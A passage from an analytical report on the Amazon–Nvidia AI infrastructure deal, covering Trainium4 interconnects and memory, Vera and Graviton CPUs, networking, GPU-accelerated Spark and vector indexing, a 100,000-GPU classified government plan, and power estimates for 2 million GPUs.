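Linking 1,152 chips will be hard whichever technology AWS uses. At Trainium3's density of 72 chips per rack, they would fill 16 racks, in a row about 10 metres long. At current speeds, plain copper cables reach about 1 metre and cables with built-in amplifying electronics less than 5, according to Hot Chips' *AI Rack Tutorial* (2025). Some links will therefore probably have to be optical. These reach 30 to 50 metres, but the established kind is less reliable than copper. Each switch also has a limited number of ports, and engineers can use extra ports either to connect more chips or to give each chip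 more bandwidth.

### What Amazon gains and what it risks

Nvidia says that developing a rack-scale system can cost billions of dollars and take years, and that NVLink Fusion customers avoid much of this. Amazon would save less than a newcomer because it has already developed switches and racks for Trainium3. It would benefit more from using the same rack design for Trainium and Nvidia GPUs. Nvidia said in 2025 that AWS was already running MGX racks at scale for Nvidia GPUs. If Trainium4 fits the same space, power supply and cooling, AWS can prepare a building before it knows which chips will arrive. That would help with the planned 2 million GPUs, whose delivery depends on scarce parts.

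The flexibility would be less useful if Trainium also needed Nvidia's switches and chiplets, because a shortage of those parts could delay both kinds of chip. Amazon could also lose some control over repairs. In the Nvidia racks that Patel and colleagues described, operators had to move all work off the rack before replacing a switch tray. Amazon designed its own racks to avoid this.

Cost is less of a worry, because Patel and colleagues doubt that AWS will pay Nvidia's usual margin of about 75% on NVLink parts. They say Nvidia has a strategic interest in keeping AWS on its network. Counterpoint Research's explanation for that interest is that Nvidia can sell the links, rack, software and now the memory technology for an accelerator it didn't design. The arrangement will be more awkward for Amazon once it sells Trainium to other companies' data centres, because it would be paying a direct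 competitor for part of each system that uses NVLink.

Amazon could use UALink to avoid this for networking. It also prefers to have several suppliers, and planned three different switches for Trainium3, the last of which uses UALink. Amazon can offer two versions of Trainium4 because much of the chip can stay the same when the links change.

NVHBM would be harder to abandon. An accelerator without its own memory controller can't use standard HBM, so Amazon would have to redesign the chip to go back. The chip designer Marvell announced similar custom memory in December 2024 with Micron, Samsung and SK hynix, and claimed up to 25% more computing area and a 70% cut in the memory interface's power, according to TechRadar's *Nvidia unveils custom high bandwidth memory*. In Marvell's *The Rapid Road Ahead for Custom HBM*, a Samsung executive predicted that custom designs would make up most of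 the HBM market by 2027 or 2028.

But Marvell has since joined NVLink Fusion, as has MediaTek, another chip designer, in a deal that included $3.5 billion from Nvidia. Counterpoint Research says Broadcom is the only large design house left without such a tie to Nvidia, and that Broadcom has no equivalent base die. For now, Amazon's safest alternative to NVHBM is standard memory, which would be somewhat slower but would let Amazon keep its choice of suppliers.

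## CPUs, networking, open models, data processing and robots

The agreement also covers equipment and software used with the accelerators. Customers could already use most of this in August 2026. The main addition was a plan to offer servers built on Vera, Nvidia's newest CPU.

| Item | On 26 August 2026 | In early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Vera inside Nvidia's GPU racks | not yet on AWS | on sale since 1 December |
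| Stand-alone Vera servers | newly announced, no date | still no date |
| Spectrum, Nvidia's Ethernet network | joint work since at least March | no product or location named |
| Nitro cards and EFA network | on sale | faster Nitro card introduced |
| Spark data processing on GPUs | on sale | on sale |
| Vector indexing on GPUs | on sale since December 2025 | on sale |
| Nemotron open models | on sale since December 2025 | another model added |
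| Nvidia technology in Amazon's warehouses | under way | under way |

### Which chip does what for an agent

Suppose a programmer asks an agent to find out why an online shop's checkout page has become slow, and to fix it. The work might go like this:

| Step | What happens | Chip |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Set-up | The agent's control program adds instructions and a list of tools to the request | CPU |
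| 2. Retrieval | A small model turns the request into numbers, and a search engine uses them to find relevant code and documents | GPU or CPU for the small model, CPU for the search |
| 3. Model call | The large model reads all this and asks to run the checkout tests | GPU or Trainium, with a host CPU supplying the data |
| 4. Code execution | The tests run in a sandbox, an isolated environment where faulty code can't damage anything else | CPU |
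| 5. Tool call | The control program asks the shop's database which orders were slow | CPU |
| 6. Model call | The large model reads the results and writes a fix | GPU or Trainium |
| 7. Check | The tests run again, and the agent returns to step 6 if they fail | CPU |

If the two model calls take 4 seconds each and the CPU steps take 20 seconds in total, the programmer waits 28 seconds. Accelerators twice as fast would save 4 seconds, while CPUs 50% faster would save almost 7. These times are invented, and an agent that reasons at length before each step would spend much more of its time on the accelerator.

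The accelerator can serve other users while the tests run. Slow CPUs do more harm in reinforcement learning, where a model learns by attempting tasks and receiving a score for each attempt. The attempts run in sandboxes, and the model can't learn from an attempt until the sandbox returns a result. Too few CPUs, or slow ones, can therefore leave expensive GPUs idle.

Some tools use GPUs too. In November AWS added GPU support to Lambda, its service for running short programs on demand, so an agent could use it to process video or run a scientific simulation. Buck also reports that the companies are working to add Cedar, a language for access rules that AWS created, to OpenShell, Nvidia's software for running agents safely. A developer could then write a rule that lets the agent above read the shop's orders but not change them, and check mathematically that no other rule makes an exception.

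### Vera and Graviton

Vera has 88 cores and can run 176 threads at once, according to GamesBeat's *Nvidia Vera CPU Architecture*. Nvidia designed the cores to run a single thread quickly. That suits an agent's scripts and tests, which often have to run step by step.

Vera can serve as the host CPU in a GPU rack, where it prepares data and keeps the GPUs supplied with work. Nvidia pairs each Vera with two Rubin GPUs, and the three chips share memory. A rack of 72 GPUs therefore has 36 Veras, and if all of AWS's 2 million additional GPUs were Rubins in these racks, they would come with 1 million Veras. AWS customers can already rent Vera in this form, in P7-VeraRubin machines, so the Vera infrastructure that Nvidia and AWS are still working to bring to customers is presumably stand-alone servers.

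In a stand-alone server, Vera runs sandboxes and other CPU work without GPUs. Nvidia sells a liquid-cooled rack with up to 256 Veras, which have 22,528 cores in total and support more than 22,500 sandboxes at once, or one per core. The first stand-alone systems went to Anthropic, OpenAI, Oracle's cloud business and SpaceXAI. AWS is therefore getting them later than Oracle, a competing cloud provider, and later than its own two biggest Trainium customers.

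Stand-alone Vera servers overlap almost completely with Graviton, Amazon's own CPU. Both use the Arm instruction set, so most software written for one should run on the other with little or no change. No equivalent of CUDA ties customers to Vera, and AWS would have to pay Nvidia for each chip. Graviton is also improving. In December AWS announced machines with the fifth generation, Graviton5, some with up to 120 terabytes of local storage and others with up to 3 terabytes of fast memory. Dotson lists databases and vector search among their uses, both of which agents rely on to retrieve data.

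Amazon calls Vera an additional option for agents and does not compare it with Graviton on price or speed. Vera is probably best suited to reinforcement learning, where a faster core may be worth a higher price if it keeps a rack of GPUs busy. For an ordinary agent that looks up an order or runs a short script, Graviton should usually be good enough, and AWS has a strong incentive to price it lower.

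Graviton might eventually take over some of Vera's work as a host, too. Nvidia says AWS's 2025 commitment to NVLink Fusion covers Graviton and Nitro as well as Trainium4. AWS could use NVLink Fusion to connect Graviton directly to Nvidia's GPUs, but it has not announced such a machine. If Amazon sells Graviton for use in other companies' data centres, which Xie and colleagues consider a big opportunity, Graviton and Vera will compete there.

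### Nitro, EFA and Spectrum

A cloud server runs customers' programs, handles network traffic and storage, and keeps customers isolated from one another. AWS moves much of the networking, storage and isolation work to separate Nitro cards, which leaves the main processor free for customers' programs. AWS says Nitro prevents anyone, including AWS staff, from accessing a customer's data, and that the cards' firmware can be updated while the server is running.

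EFA, AWS's scale-out network, also runs on the Nitro cards. Normally a program asks the operating system to send data, which delays every message. EFA lets the program bypass the operating system, so GPUs in different servers can exchange data with little delay, as BigDATAwire explains. EFA also splits the data into packets and spreads them over many routes, so one congested switch doesn't delay the whole transfer.

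The seventh-generation Nitro card, introduced on 1 December, carries up to 1.6 terabits per second, four times as much as the sixth. Haranas reports that it also handles 50% more packets per second and passes messages at 10 times the rate. The message rate matters for mixture-of-experts models because the chips running them exchange many small pieces of data.

AWS's racks of 72 ordinary Blackwell GPUs have 28.8 terabits per second of EFA bandwidth, or 400 gigabits per second for each GPU. If each Rubin GPU gets the full bandwidth of a new network card, it will have four times as much. For inference operators who process prompts on one group of machines and write answers on another, sending 10 GB of a conversation's stored data between them would then take 0.05 seconds instead of 0.2. NVLink would still be about nine times as fast as this connection.

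Customers can already make these transfers between Nvidia's chips and Amazon's, without waiting for a Trainium with Nvidia's links. In March AWS added EFA support for NIXL, an Nvidia library that moves stored conversation data between machines, and said customers could use it to build inference clusters from any combination of GPUs and Trainiums.

Spectrum is Nvidia's family of Ethernet switches, which direct traffic between servers. Nvidia sells them with its own network cards as a system for AI. The switches send each packet along a less busy route, and the cards put the packets back in order at the other end. AWS's own EFA solves much the same problem, so it isn't obvious why AWS needs Spectrum.

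The Stack's *Unsatisfied with AWS’s choice of 850+ EC2 instances types?* recounts that AWS said in March it was working with Nvidia on Spectrum, and that Nvidia repeated this to investors in May. Amazon's August account mentions only "advanced networking technology" for large training runs. StorageReview is slightly more specific, citing Spectrum "optimizations" for large GPU clusters. None of them gives a location, number of switches or date.

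AWS could put Spectrum switches in the middle of its network and keep Nitro and EFA in the servers, or it could build separate clusters for customers who want Nvidia's whole system. Keeping EFA in the servers fits the evidence better. The P7-VeraRubin machines use EFA on the new Nitro card, and Garman cited EFA's consistent performance as a reason to run Nvidia GPUs on AWS, so AWS would lose a selling point if it replaced EFA altogether.

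### Spark: 3.7 times faster than what?

Apache Spark is a widely used open-source program that splits a large data job among many machines. A retailer might use it to combine a year of sales records with stock and delivery data. AWS runs Spark for customers through its Amazon EMR service. Nvidia's cuDF library moves operations such as sorting, filtering and joining tables from the CPU to a GPU, where many cores can work on different rows at once.

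Amazon says GPUs make Spark up to 3.7 times as fast, with 30% better price-performance, and that customers don't need to change their Spark code. It measured the speed on 3 terabytes of data using TPC-DS, a standard test that imitates a retailer's data analysis. The test compared Amazon's G7 machines, which have Nvidia's small RTX PRO 4500 GPUs, with "comparable" CPU machines.

If the speed and price-performance figures come from the same test, the GPU machines cost about 2.8 times as much per hour as the CPU machines (3.7 ÷ 1.3). A job that takes four hours and costs $100 on CPUs would take about 65 minutes and cost $77 on GPUs. But for the same hourly cost as the GPU machines, a customer could rent 2.8 times as many CPU machines. If the job divided perfectly among them, Spark would run 2.8 times as fast, and the GPUs would be only 1.3 times as fast as the larger group of CPUs.

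That is still a useful saving for a company with a large Spark bill, but "up to" means many jobs will gain less. For example, a job that spends most of its time reading files from storage won't gain much from faster arithmetic.

AWS had reported a threefold gain in March, using machines with the larger RTX PRO 6000. A smaller GPU later produced a larger gain, which is odd. Better software may be the reason, or AWS may have used a different CPU baseline.

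### What a vector index is

An ordinary search index lists which documents contain each word, so it can miss a document about "laptop repairs" when someone searches for "fixing my notebook". A search engine that searches by meaning uses an AI model to turn each document into a vector, a list of perhaps 768 numbers, so that documents with similar meanings have similar numbers. It then turns the query into a vector too and looks for the documents with the closest vectors.

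Comparing the query with a billion vectors one by one would be far too slow for most uses. A vector index avoids this by linking each vector to some of its near neighbours. In the common HNSW design, the links form several layers. The top layer has only a few vectors, spread widely, and the bottom layer has all of them. A search starts at the top, moves repeatedly to whichever neighbour is closest to the query, and drops down a layer when no neighbour is closer. It usually finds very good matches after checking a tiny fraction of the vectors, though it can miss the best one.

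Building the links takes much more work than searching them. Agrawal (2026) estimates in *Unlocking GPU Powers for Vector Search in OpenSearch* that building an index of a billion vectors takes about 480 comparisons for each new vector, or 480 billion in total. The owner also has to rebuild the whole index after changing or retraining the model that makes the vectors. One music recommendation system rebuilds its index of 1.05 billion vectors every day.

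Nvidia's cuVS library builds the index on a GPU. It quickly makes a rough set of links, removes the redundant ones and adds links in the reverse direction so that every vector is reachable. The software then converts the result into a format that CPUs can search. If any step fails, OpenSearch, the open-source search engine behind the AWS service, builds the index on CPUs instead.

### Vector indexing: nine times faster, at a quarter of the cost

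AWS has offered GPU indexing in Amazon OpenSearch Service since December 2025. AWS's *Amazon OpenSearch Service adds GPU-accelerated and auto-optimized vector indexes* (2025) reported up to 10 times the indexing speed at a quarter of the cost. Amazon's August figure is up to 9 times the speed. AWS's published tests compare GPU indexing with the same service building the index only on CPUs that are doing no other work. AWS's *Build billion-scale vector databases in under an hour with GPU acceleration* gives results for managed clusters, where the customer chooses the machines, and for the serverless version, where AWS chooses them.

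| Vectors | Managed cluster, CPU only | Managed cluster, with GPUs | Speed-up, managed | Speed-up, serverless | Serverless cost, CPU only → with GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 1.4 hours | 10 minutes | 8.3 | 3.5 | $1.92 → $0.36 |
| 10 million | 8.5 hours | 37 minutes | 13.8 | 3.8 | $18.72 → $4.87 |
| 113 million | 28.7 hours | 4.5 hours | 6.4 | 3.7 | $653 → $73 |
| 1 billion | 31.9 hours | 2.8 hours | 11.4 | 3.6 | $375 → $48 |

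(The last index is cheaper than the one above it because its vectors have only 128 numbers each, instead of 1,024.)

A ninefold gain is therefore realistic on managed clusters, and two of the four tests beat it. On the serverless version, no test reached a fourfold gain. The "under an hour" in the post's title also leaves out a final merge that speeds up searches. Indexing a billion vectors took 36 minutes, and the merge took another 133 minutes.

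The cost claim of "a quarter", by contrast, is conservative for serverless customers, who paid between 11% and 26% of the CPU-only cost. Managed clusters also show large savings, but AWS counted only the cost of the cluster during the build. A customer that needs the same cluster all day to answer searches saves nothing unless it can switch to a smaller one. AWS calls these savings "situational".

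The comparison used old hardware on both sides. Agrawal lists CPU machines with Graviton2, three generations behind Graviton5, and GPU machines with the A10G, two generations behind G7. Newer CPUs would reduce the GPUs' lead, and newer GPUs would increase it. Buck says the service now uses Blackwell GPUs, so today's gain could be larger or smaller than the one in the table.

Some customers will care more about search speed during a rebuild. In Agrawal's tests with 16 programs adding data at once, a cluster without GPUs handled 400 searches per second, and 95% of them finished within 250 milliseconds. A cluster with GPUs building the index handled 1,050 searches per second, and 95% finished within 100 milliseconds.

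How much a customer saves depends mostly on how often it rebuilds its index. At the serverless prices above, GPUs would save about $119,000 a year on a billion-vector index rebuilt every day, but less than $4,000 on one rebuilt once a month. Agrawal says indexes with fewer than 500,000 vectors may not need GPUs. Serverless customers may not have to decide whether to use GPUs, since Nvidia said in June that GPU indexing was becoming the default for them.

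The Spark and indexing tests both used small GPUs, so their results say little about what Rubin will do for AI customers.

### Nemotron on Bedrock and SageMaker

Nemotron is Nvidia's family of open models, whose parameters anyone can download. AWS runs the models for customers on its Bedrock service. Customers can also use SageMaker to run them on rented machines, which takes more effort but lets customers train the models further on their own data.

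In March 2026 AWS said that Nemotron 3 Super, a model for long tasks involving several agents, would soon be on Bedrock, and that customers would be able to adapt Nemotron models there with reinforcement learning. By December SageMaker also had Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, which can process images, video and documents. An agent can use such a model to operate a computer by looking at its screen.

Open models help Nvidia sell chips, because its engineers can tune them for its own GPUs before release. They give AWS less of an advantage, since customers can run the same models on another cloud or on their own machines. Amazon also has a competing open model, Ergo. Amazon picks the hardware on Bedrock, so Nemotron's popularity there wouldn't necessarily show how much customers want Nvidia's chips.

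### Robots in Amazon's warehouses

Amazon Robotics, which develops Amazon's warehouse machines, is adopting three Nvidia products. Omniverse is software for building detailed simulations of places such as warehouses. Isaac is a set of tools for training and testing robots, largely in simulation. Jetson is a small computer inside the robot that runs the trained model.

Simulation is useful because practice on real robots is slow and mistakes break things. To teach a robot arm to pick up parcels, engineers can build a virtual warehouse and vary the lighting, the parcels and their positions thousands of times. The simulator tracks each parcel's exact position, so it can label every image automatically, which is much faster than labelling by hand. Engineers then train the model on many virtual arms at once, using data-centre GPUs, before copying it to the Jetson in a real robot.

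A model that works in simulation can still fail in a warehouse, perhaps because real cardboard bends or a gripper slips. Engineers compare the robot's behaviour with the simulation, correct the simulation and train the model again. Amazon lists this real-world validation among the uses, and StorageReview adds planning the robots' routes and safety.

Amazon doesn't say how many robots or warehouses are involved, or whether the robots have become faster or more reliable. Other companies can rent GPUs from AWS to run Nvidia's robotics software, but Amazon has given them no results from its own warehouses to help them decide whether to do so.

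## 100,000 GPUs for the US government

Amazon and Nvidia also plan to build AI factories for the US government, with 100,000 GPUs on AWS's secure infrastructure. The factories are for classified work at the Defense Department's Impact Level 6 (IL6) and above. The companies gave no date and didn't name an agency, site or GPU model.

A cloud for classified work has to be physically separate from the one AWS rents to everyone else, so AWS can't serve these customers with spare GPUs from its ordinary data centres.

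### The Defense Department's impact levels

Impact levels determine which information a cloud service may hold. The Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA) assesses each service and gives it a provisional authorisation for a particular level. An agency that wants to run a system on the service then needs approval from one of its own officials, who accepts the remaining risk.

The table combines the rules in DISA's *Cloud Service Provider (CSP) Security Requirements Guide (SRG)* (2025) with the authorisations listed in AWS's *Department of Defense Cloud Service Provider Security Requirements Guide*. DISA's guide has no level 1 or 3.

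| Level | Information | Who may share the hardware | Provider's staff with access | AWS regions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IL2 | Public, or unclassified and not very sensitive | Anyone | No restriction | Ordinary US regions, GovCloud |
| IL4 | Sensitive but unclassified | Other customers, with strong separation in software | US citizens, nationals and other "US persons" | GovCloud |
| IL5 | More sensitive unclassified data, including national-security systems | Federal users only | Same as IL4 | GovCloud |
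| IL6 | Classified, up to Secret | Federal users only, in buildings approved for classified work | US citizens with clearances | Secret Region |

Amazon calls IL6 "one of the highest government security classifications", which is misleading. IL6 is a standard for clouds and covers data only up to Secret, the middle of the three US classification levels. DISA's guide has no level above IL6, so Amazon's "and above" presumably means Top Secret work, which follows separate rules. AWS has had a Top Secret region since 2014.

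Civilian agencies use a different programme, FedRAMP, for unclassified work. IL6 starts from FedRAMP's strictest set of controls and adds others for classified systems. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *FedRAMP Releases Its Consolidated Rules for 2026* (2026), FedRAMP replaced its Low, Moderate and High levels with lettered classes in 2026. Newer documents may therefore use different names for the same controls.

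### What IL6 requires

A technician who replaces a failed GPU in an IL6 data centre must be a US citizen with at least a Secret clearance. Even a cleaner needs a background investigation or an escort to enter the server room. The company and its top managers need clearances too, and at least five employees must have passed a deeper investigation so they can attend higher-level meetings with the government.

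The cloud has to be a closed environment with its own computing, storage and management systems. Users connect through SIPRNet, the Defense Department's network for Secret information, or through other approved private circuits. Someone has to bring a new AI model into the closed environment before an engineer can use it, while a commercial customer can download one from the internet.

Federal agencies can share the same machines because DISA accepts software separation between them, but other customers must use physically separate hardware. So if agencies used only 60,000 of the GPUs one night, AWS couldn't rent the other 40,000 to a start-up. In its ordinary regions, AWS can fill quiet periods with work from thousands of customers. The classified GPUs will probably be idle more of the time, unless agencies reserve them for long periods.

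DISA expects an IL6 cloud to be an exact or close copy of the provider's commercial one, so AWS could install the same Rubin systems it rents to companies, including their Nitro cards.

### Amazon's $50 billion pledge

Amazon had already announced on 24 November 2025 that it would invest up to $50 billion in AI data centres for US government customers, adding nearly 1.3 gigawatts of capacity across AWS's Top Secret, Secret and GovCloud regions. It planned to break ground in 2026 and gave no completion date.

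Dave Levy, the vice president who runs AWS's public-sector business, repeated both figures in the summer of 2026 and called the 1.3 gigawatts a "goal". The $50 billion was the upper limit of a planned investment, although Washington Technology's *AWS launches Secret Cloud for industry’s classified workloads* (2026) describes it as an investment the company "made" in November.

The pledge is easily big enough to include the 100,000 GPUs. Based on Nvidia's product page, 100,000 Rubins would need about 250 megawatts, or 19% of the pledged 1.3 gigawatts. The same share of the pledged money would be just under $10 billion.

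Neither company has linked the two announcements, but they probably overlap, because the pledge covered the same classified regions and already included Nvidia hardware. If so, the August plan mostly describes how AWS will use part of an existing commitment. The rest of the pledge could go to Trainium chips, which Amazon also included, and to unclassified work in GovCloud.

### Whether they count towards the 2 million

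Amazon says that AI factories will hold some of the 2 million GPUs, and it uses the same term for the government's data centres, so the 100,000 are probably part of the 2 million. Edwards (2026), in *AWS, NVIDIA to Deploy 2M GPUs, Build Federal AI Factories*, also describes the federal project as part of the wider expansion.

Neither company has confirmed whether the 2 million GPUs include the 100,000 for the government, and only the larger plan has dates. If they are included, the government gets 5% of the 2 million; otherwise, AWS is planning 2.1 million in total.

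Some of the federal GPUs could go to a military base or a government laboratory instead of AWS's own buildings. Amazon says the AI Factories it installs for customers can handle work at every classification level up to Top Secret, and DISA's rules allow IL6 clouds both on and off Defense Department property.

### Other large government systems

The closest comparison is a pair of Nvidia systems planned for the Energy Department's Argonne National Laboratory. Nvidia says they will have a combined 2,200 exaflops of "AI performance". If that figure refers to sparse FP4 speed, which is about 20 petaflops for an ordinary Blackwell GPU, the two systems would have about 110,000 GPUs.

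| | GPUs | H100-equivalents | Main use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal AI factories, if all Blackwell Ultra | 100,000 | about 250,000 | Classified work |
| Federal AI factories, if all Rubin | 100,000 | about 880,000 | Classified work |
| Argonne's two systems | about 110,000 | about 280,000 | Scientific research |

If AWS's 100,000 GPUs were Rubins, they would have about three times the computing power of Argonne's. But Argonne's two systems will be in one place with a network between them, which makes it easier to use many of the GPUs on a single problem. AWS has one Secret and one Top Secret region in the east, and one of each in the west. If it divided the Rubins equally among the four, each region would have about 220,000 H100-equivalents, less than Argonne's two systems combined. The federal AI factories may therefore be better suited to serving many agencies at once than to training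 one very large model.

AWS has planned larger projects for single customers. It is building an "AI Zone" in Saudi Arabia with up to 150,000 AI chips for HUMAIN, a Saudi AI company. AWS's contract with OpenAI covers hundreds of thousands of Nvidia GPUs.

### Agencies, contracts and sites

As of early December 2026, neither Amazon nor Nvidia appears to have named an agency, contract or site for the 100,000 GPUs. Several agencies could plausibly use them, because they already have arrangements with AWS for classified or defence work.

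| Customer | Existing arrangement with AWS |
|---|---|
| The 18 intelligence agencies | A contract called C2E, with up to $1 billion in credits through October 2030 |
| Defense Department | The Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability contract |
| National Security Agency | A contract known as "Wild and Stormy" |
| National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) | A cloud for secret nuclear data, announced in June 2026 |
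| Defence contractors | Secret Cloud for Industry, an IL6 service that Northrop Grumman was the first contractor to use |

The intelligence agencies have the longest history with AWS. In 2013 the CIA signed a $600 million contract for AWS to supply cloud services to all of them, according to Washington Technology. The new credits cover part of the cost of moving systems to AWS, and the amount depends on the value agencies get after the move. AWS has good reason to offer the credits if it is about to install GPUs that can be used only for government work.

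NNSA, which maintains the country's nuclear weapons, has described its plans in more detail than most agencies. Its cloud is the first with agency-wide authorisation to process Secret/Restricted Data, which covers nuclear-weapons information. Engineers will use it for design, simulation and data analysis, according to NNSA (2026). It will also run the agency's first projects under the Genesis Mission, a federal programme to speed up science with AI. NNSA didn't mention GPUs, though this work seems likely to need a large number of them.

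### Why agencies want current chips

When Amazon announced the pledge, AWS chief executive Matt Garman argued that national security requires "industry-leading infrastructure" for AI research inside the government, according to SiliconANGLE's *Amazon announces $50B investment to expand AI and supercomputing capabilities* (2025). AWS sells that infrastructure, but his basic point is sound. An analyst whose data can't leave a classified network can't process it on the fast GPUs outside. If classified clouds receive new chips years late, their users may also have to use older or smaller models.

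Amazon gives the example of software that searches satellite images, sensor readings and historical patterns for threats, a job that can take people weeks. Brandon Williams, who runs NNSA, said the agency's AWS cloud would connect its laboratories and factories and give them access to advanced computing. Deseret News (2025) reported that other national-security officials argue the US needs advanced AI to keep up with its adversaries and to process the huge amount of data that modern conflicts produce.

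These arguments explain why classified networks need current GPUs, but not why they need 100,000. In the AgentX coding test, a Blackwell Ultra GPU processed about 6,400 tokens per second, and the median request had about 142,000 tokens. By a rough calculation, 100,000 of these GPUs could handle about 390 million requests of that size a day, or about 390 per person if a million officials and contractors had access.

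That is far more requests than anyone needs for asking a chatbot questions, but an agent can make dozens for one task, so heavy users could get through 390 in a day. Having 100,000 GPUs seems reasonable if agents become a normal part of classified work or if agencies train their own models, but excessive if most officials use AI only occasionally.

### Reliance on AWS and Nvidia

An AWS outage in October 2025 caused errors across cloud systems used by state and local agencies and showed how much government websites and health systems depend on the company. Deseret News mentioned the outage in its coverage of the $50 billion pledge a month later. Amazon said it had fully dealt with the incident and was working on its resilience.

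The same outage wouldn't necessarily have reached the classified regions, which run separately. But if those regions are close copies of the commercial ones, they could have the same design faults. An agency that moved all its classified AI work to AWS would have nowhere else to run it during a failure.

Agencies can choose other clouds. Azure Government Secret also has an IL6 authorisation, according to Microsoft's *Department of Defense (DoD) Impact Level 6 (IL6)*. Constantin (2026) reports in *CoreWeave & Leidos are building a classified AI cloud for US spies* that the AI cloud company CoreWeave and the defence contractor Leidos plan to offer CoreWeave's cloud in data centres accredited for highly sensitive intelligence. DISA requires Defense Department users to be able to move their data out of a commercial cloud at any time, which makes switching easier.

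Nvidia is harder to avoid, because CoreWeave's cloud runs mainly on Nvidia GPUs and Argonne's new systems will too. That makes it easier to move software between them and AWS, but a shortage of Nvidia chips or a flaw in their design could affect all three at once. Agencies could reduce this risk by using Amazon's Trainium chips for some of their work, but they would then depend even more on Amazon.

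### How much the public will learn

Outsiders will find this plan much harder to follow than the rest of the agreement. AWS says it can't name many of the defence customers with approved systems on its cloud. Customers have to ask their AWS account executive for the list of services in the Secret Region, so the public may not be able to tell when Rubin machines arrive there or how many.

Even less is public about what agencies will do with the GPUs. Deseret News expected the infrastructure in the 2025 pledge to support intelligence analysis and military planning, and raised surveillance and oversight as issues. For an IL6 authorisation, DISA checks whether the cloud can protect secret information. An official at the agency using the cloud decides whether to accept the security risk of a particular system. Neither approval covers whether the agency should use AI for surveillance or to help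 plan an attack.

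## How much electricity two million GPUs need

AWS would need about 6.4 gigawatts of power capacity to run 2 million more Nvidia GPUs, including cooling and other overheads. The figure could plausibly be anywhere from 4.8 to 8.5 gigawatts. A large nuclear reactor produces about 1 gigawatt. Amazon and Nvidia haven't published an estimate, so this one is based on the power of a single rack.

### From one rack to 2 million GPUs

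Engineers plan a data centre around the most power each rack can draw. A rack of 72 Blackwell Ultras needs up to 142 kilowatts, according to CRN's *Schneider Electric, Nvidia Form Design Partnership For Massive AI Deployments*. Nvidia gives a maximum of 227 kilowatts for a Vera Rubin rack, which also has 72 GPUs. The best public figure for Rubin Ultra dates from March 2025, when Huang said the planned rack of 144 GPUs would take 600 kilowatts, as Data Center Dynamics reported.

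Dividing a rack's power by its number of GPUs gives each GPU's share, which includes power for CPUs, network cards and switches. A Rubin's share is 3.15 kilowatts, of which the GPU itself accounts for up to 2.3. Nvidia raised the GPU's power rating from 1.8 kilowatts before the launch, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly boosts Vera Rubin performance to ward hyperscalers off AMD Instinct*. For 2 million Rubins, that increase adds more than 1 gigawatt.

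A data centre also uses electricity for cooling and for converting power to the right voltage. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) measures this overhead by dividing the site's total power by the power its computers use. AWS reports an average PUE of 1.14 for 2025, so its sites used another 14 watts for every 100 watts of computing.

| | Blackwell Ultra | Rubin | Rubin Ultra, as announced in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
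| Maximum power per rack | 142 kW | 227 kW | 600 kW |
| GPUs per rack | 72 | 72 | 144 |
| Power per GPU | 1.97 kW | 3.15 kW | 4.17 kW |
| With a PUE of 1.14 | 2.25 kW | 3.59 kW | 4.75 kW |
| If all 2 million were this model | 4.5 GW | 7.2 GW | 9.5 GW |

Other sources give figures close to the Blackwell Ultra result. SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA GB300 NVL72* gives 2.12 kilowatts per GPU, including a share of the cooling. Schneider Electric's *7,536 kW, Tier III, IEC, Chilled Water, Liquid-cooled AI Clusters (NVIDIA GB300)* describes a hall for 3,456 of these GPUs, which works out to 2.18 kilowatts each.

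Figures for Rubin vary much more. Supermicro's *DCBBS Blueprints for NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72* allows 5 megawatts for 1,152 Rubins, or 4.3 kilowatts each, which probably includes storage, extra networking and a safety margin. Nvidia's product page gives 40,000 Rubins per 100 megawatts, or 2.5 kilowatts each.

Nvidia's low figure probably assumes that racks share power. If a site reserves 227 kilowatts for every rack, much of that power goes unused, because the racks rarely all reach their maximum together. Nvidia sells software that moves the unused allowance to racks that need it, which it says lets a site fit up to 40% more GPUs into the same power supply. Dividing 3.59 kilowatts by 1.4 gives about 2.6, close to the product page's figure. But Nvidia says training leaves less power to share than inference does, and the full 40% depends on a particular cooling design. AWS hasn't said whether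 it will use this method.

### What Rubin Ultra will need

Rubin Ultra may be smaller than Nvidia announced. *Nvidia's Kyber rack for Rubin Ultra reportedly delayed to 2028* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) reported in July that Nvidia had replaced the four-die GPU with a two-die version because of manufacturing problems. It also reported, citing SemiAnalysis, that the 144-GPU Kyber rack had been delayed to 2028. Nvidia replied that its "roadmap is intact" but didn't say whether it meant the original roadmap or a revised one.

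A two-die Rubin Ultra would probably need about as much power as a Rubin, and it would have about half the computing power Nvidia first announced for the Rubin Ultra. The newer mix of GPUs described earlier, with 600,000 Rubin Ultras, would then have the computing power of about 16 million H100s instead of 22 million.

The rack's power is uncertain too. Lockwood, who examined the version Nvidia displayed in 2026, could not tell whether it still needed 600 kilowatts or 300. For 144 GPUs, 300 kilowatts looks too low. It works out to 2.1 kilowatts per GPU, which is less than the rating of a single Rubin even before adding its share of the power used by the rack's other equipment.

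### Low, middle and high cases

The low case uses the older mix of GPUs described earlier, the high case uses the newer mix, and the middle case is halfway between the two. All power figures include cooling.

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blackwell Ultra, at 2.25 kW | 1,000,000 | 600,000 | 200,000 |
| Rubin | 1,000,000 | 1,100,000 | 1,200,000 |
| Rubin Ultra | none | 300,000 | 600,000 |
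| Power per Rubin | 2.5 kW (Nvidia) | 3.6 kW | 4.3 kW (Supermicro) |
| Power per Rubin Ultra | none | 3.6 kW (two dies) | 4.75 kW (four dies) |
| **Total** | **4.8 GW** | **6.4 GW** | **8.5 GW** |

The total depends most on how much power AWS reserves for each Rubin-generation GPU. The middle case assumes 3.6 kilowatts. Assuming 2.5 kilowatts instead lowers the total to 4.9 gigawatts, and assuming 4.3 raises it to 7.4. Changing only the mix of GPUs gives totals from 5.8 to 6.9 gigawatts.

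PUE changes the estimate a little less. AWS expected its newest cooling and electrical equipment to achieve a PUE of 1.08, according to Data Center Dynamics (2024), which would reduce the middle case to 6.0 gigawatts. AWS's *United Kingdom Sustainability Fact Sheet* (2026) gives 1.23 for its London data centres, which would raise the middle case to 6.9 gigawatts. PUE is a yearly average, so a site in a hot place needs more cooling power on a summer afternoon than its PUE indicates.

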